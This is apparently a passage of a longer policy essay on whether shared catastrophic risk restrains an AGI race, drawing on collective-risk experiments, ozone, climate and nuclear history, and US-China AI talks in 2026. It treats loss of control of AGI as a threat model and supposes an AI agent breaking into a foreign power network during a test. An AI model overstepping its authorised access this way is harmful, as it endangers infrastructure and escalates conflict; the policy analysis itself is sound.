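Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so researchers have tested what people will give up to avoid a shared danger by giving small groups real money that they risked losing together.

### Groups that lose their savings together

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If the fund fell short, they risked losing all of that money. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest, and players knew their group's risk from the start. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so nobody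 got a contribution back.

| Risk of losing savings if the group fails | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the players were right not to pay, because avoiding the risk cost more than it was worth. Their choice doesn't mean that people ignore 10% risks. If the fair share had been €2 instead of €20, paying would have left each player with €38, compared with an average of €36 for doing nothing.

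The 90% groups are the more worrying result, because half of them failed even though failure was plainly the worse outcome. Each player's best choice depended on what the others did. If the other five gave €20 each, a player did best to give €20 as well, but if they gave nothing, the player could not reach €120 alone and would only waste money by contributing. Each player could also hope that somebody else would cover the shortfall. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. The groups that failed at 90% narrowly missed the target, so they spent nearly as much as safety required and were still at risk.

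Later groups have often done better. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the 90% game with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. All 50 groups with usable data reached the target, including 24 in which every player started with €40, as in the original. They gave generously in the early rounds and stopped once they were safe. In the other 26 groups, players started with between €20 and €60. These groups also avoided the disaster, but they divided the cost unfairly, with the poorest players giving 71% of their money and the richest 47%.

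Group size and communication also matter. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which students in southern China played at a 50% risk, and some groups could exchange answers to a few yes-or-no questions between rounds.

| Players in the group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
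|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Wang and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in northern China and among volunteers from 33 countries. This is mildly encouraging for a race between two states, although each figure comes from 8 to 11 groups. The players who communicated also overestimated the danger, with 61% saying they would lose their money if they failed, although the true risk was 50%.

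Living through a real disaster seems to have changed cooperation little. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* compares players before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, in a game where they had to give an average of 50 each to avoid a collective loss. The average contribution rose only from 49.6 to 50.4, a difference that could be due to chance. This somewhat supports Tan's doubt that a limited AI disaster would make governments cooperate, though a pandemic is a poor proxy for an accident caused by the players' own choices.

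All these players could prevent the loss by contributing. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, tested a rare, severe loss that contributions could not prevent and found that it did not change cooperation. Similarly, the catastrophe cancels out of Tan's model because a state can't make it less likely by waiting.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

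Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know. In 2012 they compared a known threshold with one that could lie anywhere within a wide range, and they later added narrower ranges. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they predicted that cooperation would succeed when the uncertainty was small and collapse once it passed a certain level.

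Ten players each received €31 and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
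| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The prices explain the collapse. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range cut the risk by 1 percentage point. The buyer gained €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gained by leaving the purchase to someone else. When the range was 145 to 155, a chip cut the risk by 10 points and was worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it cost. Buying an expensive chip stopped being worthwhile for the buyer once the range was wider than about 16 chips.

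The 40% success rate in the 145–155 groups probably understates how well they did. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) calculate in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that those groups' purchases gave them a 75% chance of avoiding the loss, averaged over all possible thresholds. The chance was close to zero for the groups facing the widest range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less damage in the 2012 experiment than uncertainty about the threshold.

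Hurlstone and colleagues ran their own version, with 40 groups of six playing ten rounds. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of the groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% gave at least $120. Other groups started with the wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. At least $120 was given by 70% of the groups whose range narrowed to $108 to $132, and by 40% of those whose range narrowed to $84 to $156. With ten groups in each version, neither improvement over 30% was statistically significant.

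Even the well-informed groups were careless. After the narrower warning, an extra $2 from each player would have raised a group's total from $120 to $132 and removed all risk, but only 20% of the groups contributed that much.

Groups may fail to reach even a known threshold if it is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested 150 groups of five online. When the threshold was known, all the groups succeeded if it required half of their money, but only 64% did if it required three-quarters. When the threshold was uncertain, the success rates were 80% and 28%.

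The AGI race has the same problem in a worse form. Nobody knows how capable AI can become before people lose control of it, and some experts doubt that such a point exists. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can agree to advance at the speed of safety research because they know where their safety threshold is. If two governments' estimates of the danger point differed by several years of progress, each might hope that one more advance would be harmless. The abilities that the Singapore Consensus proposes to track could serve as warnings, but these experiments suggest that vague warnings would have little effect.

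Cooperation should be easier with only two racers. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, contributing a chip brings each player €0.20, so ten players face a prisoner's dilemma whenever a chip costs between €0.20 and €2. Two players would face one only if a chip cost between €0.20 and €0.40, because each would receive half of the joint benefit.

### From players to governments

The experiments leave out the feature of the race that worries Aschenbrenner most, which is that one side could gain power over the others. A player who gave nothing ended up a few euros richer, and nobody lost their independence. The games therefore test whether people will pay to avoid a shared loss, but provide little evidence about whether they would give up a chance to dominate a rival.

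The players also had better information than governments do. They saw every contribution at the end of each round, so nobody could cheat in secret, and they could trust what the researchers told them about the risk. American and Chinese officials may not agree that there is a danger.

The small stakes in the experiments are less of a problem than they look. People may be more careless with €40 than with their lives, which would make the experiments too pessimistic. But a player decides only for herself, while a head of government decides for millions of people, listens to generals and companies, and may care more about staying in office. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the results.

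We can therefore learn almost nothing about states from the exact success rates. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that realistic numbers are extremely difficult to choose even for climate change, which their game imitates. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because only one condition changes at a time. They give some reason to think that a clear threshold, a small group and a chance to communicate would also help governments, but they don't show that these conditions would outweigh rivalry.

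### Real dangers compared

Governments have faced shared dangers with far more at stake. The cases differ in how much of the harm the acting state bears, whether its own restraint reduces the danger, and whether others can verify that restraint.

| Danger | Harm to the acting state | Does its own restraint help? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Large compared with the cost of prevention | Yes, substantially | Mostly |
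| Climate change | A small share of the harm from its own emissions | Yes, but only slightly | Mostly |
| Nuclear attack | Retaliation, and possibly nuclear winter | Yes, unless the enemy is about to strike | Missiles well, warheads less well |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Total | Yes, unless a rival runs the same test | Not in wartime |
| Loss of control of AGI | Total in the worst case | Disputed | Only partly at present |

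### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and so cause skin cancer in countries that never made them.

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the value to Americans of controlling these gases, in 1985 dollars. If only the United States cut its use, it would spend $21 billion and gain $1,373 billion, about 65 times as much, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If other countries joined in, the gain would rise to $3,575 billion at the same cost. The agency had to put a money value on the lives saved, many of them far in the future, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit from acting alone would have been more than six times the cost.

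On these figures, the United States was in the position of a state in table (b) above. Restraint was its best choice whatever others did, and it had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because a treaty would more than double its benefit.

Other countries had more reason to free-ride. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Hurlstone and colleagues, drawing on Barrett's work, argue that this threat turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because staying out became costly once enough countries had joined. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has now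 ratified the treaty.

Countries report how much ozone-depleting gas they produce, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. It took years to catch this cheating, but the delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly and one country's secret CFC factory doesn't threaten another country's survival.

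Substitutes made the treaty much easier. Chemical companies could sell other coolants, and consumers still had refrigerators. Tegmark's "tool AI" would be a similar substitute for AGI, though a poor one for a government that wants military superiority.

### Climate change

A country that emits carbon dioxide bears only a small part of the harm it causes. In 2010 an American government working group estimated that the United States bears between 7% and 23% of the harm from an extra tonne. Suppose a tonne does $50 of harm worldwide and the emitting country bears 10% of it. A government that cares only about its own citizens would spend up to $5 to avoid emitting that tonne. It would reject a measure that costs $20, even though the measure would prevent $50 of harm worldwide.

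Each country's emissions cuts help, because fuel left in the ground causes no warming. But no country can stop climate change alone, and some of the fuel it saves may be sold more cheaply and burned elsewhere. The central problem is free-riding, because every country benefits from the cuts, including those that make none.

The climate treaties have had no penalty comparable to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada left it in 2011 without penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Checking emissions is a smaller obstacle, because governments keep records of the coal, oil and gas they use, and satellites can help confirm them.

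In the experiments with uncertain thresholds, groups pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged. Hurlstone and colleagues see the same pattern in the Paris talks, where countries' pledges add up to less than their shared goal requires.

Climate change, the usual example of a shared danger that fails to restrain anyone, is a weak guide to how countries would treat a risk of human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone in the United States, which is why even a small cut in the risk was worth trillions of dollars to Americans in the calculation above. That value is large even though the country has only about 4% of the world's people and its share of the deaths would be smaller than its estimated share of climate harm.

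### Nuclear weapons

Retaliation is a national penalty because the victim aims it at the attacker. Tan's contrast between nuclear weapons and AGI holds only if a state can avoid that penalty by not striking.

Nuclear winter would harm an attacker even if nobody retaliated. In 1983, Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years, and a Los Alamos study found a much smaller climate effect for a war between India and Pakistan.

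Tan's formula for a first strike can include this harm. Let *N* be the attacker's loss from the smoke of its own attack. The attacker suffers it whether or not the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, so it will strike only if victory is worth more than:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D* + *N*) / *π*

If a strike is certain to succeed (*π* = 1) and costs 10, victory needs to be worth only 10 to justify it without nuclear winter, but 510 if nuclear winter adds a harm *N* of 500. A shared harm can therefore deter a state that doesn't fear retaliation, if waiting would avoid the harm. If the enemy were about to launch an attack that would produce just as much smoke, the state would suffer *N* whether or not it struck first, so *N* would cancel out, as the catastrophe does in the AGI race.

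It is hard to tell whether fear of nuclear winter has restrained any government. The world's arsenals peaked in 1986 at around 70,000 warheads and then fell sharply, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him. But the Cold War was ending at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept thousands of warheads and went on planning to use them if necessary, which suggests that fear of retaliation was the main restraint.

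Arms control has gone furthest where states could check each other. By the early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people everywhere, including in the countries doing the testing. The 1963 test ban stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The negotiators couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so underground testing continued. The treaty removed most of the shared harm from fallout, but it didn't stop the arms race.

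The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme that included smallpox, which could have spread back to Soviet cities. Soviet leaders accepted that shared danger partly because they suspected that the Americans were cheating too. AI research is more like biological weapons research than like missile silos, since much of it takes place indoors and has civilian uses.

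### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the gas would radiate its heat away too quickly.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. They found that energy losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. They still recommended further study because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

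One government's secret project judged this global risk for everyone. The people who would have died had no say, and neither did most of the officials paying for the bomb. Germany may have faced a similar question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg couldn't assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the prospect. But Speer said Germany dropped its bomb project because it would take too long to help in the war.

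With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1942, Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million, mentioned above, meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed about 30,000 people a day, so a planner who counted only people then alive would have accepted the risk if the bomb was likely to shorten the war by even a few hours. The 10% risk that Hendrycks and colleagues think some officials might tolerate would mean more than 800 million expected deaths today.

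The episode shows that scientists in a wartime race could raise a possible global danger and get time to study it. It doesn't show that a state would stop for such a danger, because the physicists concluded that there was almost none. Unlike AI researchers, they had a question narrow enough for a few people to answer on paper.

Even good physicists can miscalculate. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

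The race also continued after its original purpose was gone. The project's leaders had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but by late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

### Kinds of global public good

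A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, but that alone doesn't determine whether states will provide it. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) applies Barrett's classification, which sorts such goods by whose efforts matter.

| Kind | What provides the good | Barrett's example | Possible counterpart in AI |
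|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effort | Everyone's contributions added together | Slowing climate change | Several careless projects, each adding some risk |
| Single best effort | One state or group that does enough | Deflecting an asteroid | A solution to the problem of control |
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Securing nuclear materials | A leak or accident at the worst-run laboratory |
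| Mutual restraint | States refraining from an action | Not using nuclear weapons | States not racing |

Single-best-effort goods are the easiest to provide. If an asteroid threatened the United States, the American government would try to deflect it even if other countries paid nothing. Grace puts the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in this group and expects that some government would seriously try to solve it if there were no race. But if American researchers learned how to control AGI and a Chinese project didn't use the method, China could still lose control. So once somebody has found the solution, safety depends on the weakest link.

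Part of the dispute about racing is over which of these kinds safety belongs to. Aschenbrenner treats safety as something one careful leader can provide for everybody. Katzke and Futerman treat it as mutual restraint, because they think no leader is likely to be careful enough while racing. Tan's saviour premium shows why the first view is dangerous when two rivals both hold it.

The non-use of nuclear weapons is the closest of Barrett's examples to a bargain not to race. It requires no joint budget, and each state has to forgo an advantage it could take. Grace notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although doing so would sometimes have helped a nuclear power fight a country that had none. Fear of direct retaliation can't fully explain the restraint in those cases. Barrett credits a taboo, which grew partly from a shared understanding of what nuclear war would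 mean. Grace suggests that a similar taboo could form around superintelligence if every state capable of building it understood the danger.

The comparison between the nuclear taboo and restraint on AGI is weakest on how restraint begins. The nuclear taboo developed after two cities had been destroyed and everyone could see what the weapon did. States also kept their bombs without using them, so restraint didn't leave them defenceless. A nuclear attack would be obvious within minutes, and other nuclear powers could still respond. A state that holds back from AGI has no finished system in reserve, and it may not know that a rival has broken the agreement until the rival is far ahead.

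## What the United States and China have done

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents, but neither had agreed to slow down. Officials on both sides mention the shared danger, but American officials usually treat losing to China as the greater danger.

### What each government says

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In early September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). A government that believed this literally would have an enmity of about 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model and would accept a large risk of disaster to avoid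 defeat. But he was speaking at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, and later that month he handled talks with Chinese officials about AI accidents.

American policy statements also combine competition with concern about risk. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, described a race for global dominance and called for research on controlling AI and for tests of whether advanced models threaten national security. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" but warned of "some bad elements". In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he promised not to allow any "globalist regulation".

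Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency systems. He also said China must become self-reliant in the technology. In July 2026, he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

These appeals would be more convincing if China had to give something up to make them. A country that is behind has little to lose by asking the leader to share its technology or accept common rules. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times, reported that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Wang was describing relations in general, but a Chinese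 government worried about a decisive American lead in AI would want the same promise.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Much of the American case for racing assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first, and some Chinese companies certainly are. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive did the same in February 2025, when his company announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries.

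It is less clear that the Chinese government shares the companies' goal of building AGI. An army can use AI to make decisions faster without having AGI. China's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", set targets for adoption, including the use of AI devices and agents across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027. This fits Astral Codex Ten's view that China's leaders care mostly about using AI in the economy and the armed forces.

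China also seems to be buying too few chips for a country in a desperate race. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his opinion that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in making American chip policy look successful. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and expected it to decide everything, would probably buy every good chip it could. But a government expecting a long race might reasonably avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

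Xi's support for open-source AI also suggests that China isn't seeking a decisive advantage, since a state can't keep one in a model that anyone can download. But openness also makes sense for a country that is behind, because it attracts users and weakens the leader's hold on the market. China could stop publishing its best models if it took the lead.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and that the government wants a strong, independent AI industry. There is much weaker evidence that the government has decided to sacrifice safety to reach AGI first. But companies could reach AGI without a government plan to do so.

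American policy may also help create the rival that American officials fear. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026), Edemilson Paraná describes a cycle in which American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine and the account flatters China, but it fits well with Chinese companies' efforts to replace American chips.

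### The September agreement

The two governments had been preparing for talks since Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China then confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on governing AI, and both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing it, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). But before Trump's visit, a White House memo had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

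US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Linking AI to trade gave the talks an existing forum, but it may expose them to trade disputes. The current tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

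| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Accidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on terms | Both leaders will use "super intelligence" | None mentioned |

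The United States and China have not settled on a shared name for AI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference probably has little practical effect, since Trump uses his term for AI in general.

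Neither list defines an incident, which is a more serious problem. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), but that category could cover many incidents or very few. Paul Triolo, the China specialist quoted earlier, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

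The channel could be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. China might assume that the United States had ordered it and retaliate. A quick call could prevent that, but only if the American government already knew what had happened. After discovering the Medicare breach, OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, which would be far too slow in this case. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its best AI had become.

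The White House limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

### The November talks

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue did not include any commitment to slow AI development.

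Exchanging testing methods is one way for the United States and China to share safety research that benefits both. But some tests are sensitive because they show which dangerous abilities a developer has learned to look for.

The two countries continued to compete over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

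Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Trump's statements are compatible if he meant rules that each country would make for itself.

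The most striking result of the meeting was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. In one version he gave, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second is much weaker, because a commander could approve an operation and then let AI choose the targets.

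VOA found that neither version appeared in the written statements after the meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi publicly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

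It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but that plan covers much more than AI.

The two countries have been slow to complete even modest agreements. In September their armed forces promised to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing accidents and communicating in a crisis. They held talks in November but had not finished it by early December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

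### Why they accept warnings but not a slowdown

Both governments have accepted steps that might reduce the harm from accidents without affecting who is ahead. Tan's model shows why such steps are easy to accept. In the example with an AGI worth 100, suppose that warnings and shared tests reduced each state's loss from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 900. At a 20% risk of losing control, each state would gain 20 on average, whether it led or followed. But going first would still leave a state 70 better off than following, as before, so both states should welcome these measures and keep racing.

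The warnings could make restraint slightly harder. If both states could still wait, each would need to be 39% sure that its rival would wait, up from 35% without the warnings, because the catastrophe they want to avoid would be less severe. The effect is small, and fewer misunderstandings could also build trust, so this is a poor reason to reject the warnings.

The governments' conduct therefore fits both Tan's argument that shared danger deters no one and the argument that losing the race matters more than that danger. It doesn't refute the claim that the two states are in a trust game, since each may be racing because it expects the other to.

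Officials' statements help a little to separate these explanations. In Tan's explanation, states know that a catastrophe is likely and deploy anyway, but Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" suggests that he doesn't expect one. Bessent's warnings about China are a much better fit for the fear of losing. American policy closely resembles Amodei's plan to seek safety cooperation while keeping export controls, but it lacks the slower pace he also wants. China's conduct is harder to explain because we don't know whether its leaders believe they are in a race to AGI.

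Tegmark's prediction that both countries would forbid uncontrollable AGI at home has been the least accurate so far, since neither has done so. He could reply that their leaders don't yet understand the danger. His argument about what governments should do would then still stand, but his prediction would depend on those leaders changing their minds, which they may never do.

Domestic politics is another possible explanation, at least for the United States. American states are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because residents object to their noise and their use of water and electricity. Trump has largely directed his warnings about China at people who want to limit data centres or slow AI development. Competition with China is a useful argument against them whether or not he fears an AI-armed China. Kratsios's objection to "a globalist scheme of control" is also partly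 ideological, and he might still hold it if he thought AI were more dangerous.

Lack of verification is an obstacle to a slowdown, but probably not the main one. If the two governments wanted a slowdown and lacked only a way to verify it, they would have good reason to start the years of work that Harack and colleagues think verification needs. The September lists mention neither inspections nor research on how to carry them out.

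These efforts are still at an early stage. Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but their arms race continued for decades. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations will allow.

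### What the companies did

Some companies building advanced AI have urged more caution than their government has. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". AI companies have also paused training without waiting for competitors to do the same.

The endorsements are weak evidence of restraint, because signing a letter commits a company to little. A company may also support a common limit because it would bind its competitors. The three companies in Gan's model would all gain from a common speed limit, yet each races without one. Paraná points out that OpenAI has at other times described AI as a race that the United States "can and must win".

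The pauses are better evidence because a company that stops training gives up some progress. They show that a developer can sometimes stop unilaterally, even in a competitive market. A company might do this if it thought its own system was adding to the danger, which is the same reason the states in table (b) hold back.

Companies' behavior is a poor guide to how states will behave. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, but unlike a state, it can't be invaded by its competitors. It can also resume training whenever it likes, so a pause of a few weeks might do it very little harm. Such a pause would use up only a small part of the United States' lead over China. Pauses by American companies also aren't evidence of how Chinese companies or the Chinese government would respond to a longer one.

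The companies' warnings could still change what governments believe. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in a 2025 advertisement that America must win the "AI War", is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA reported that on 22 November 2026 he published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Two days before the essay appeared, Bessent had argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He said the Chinese models were already playing a part in cyberattacks.
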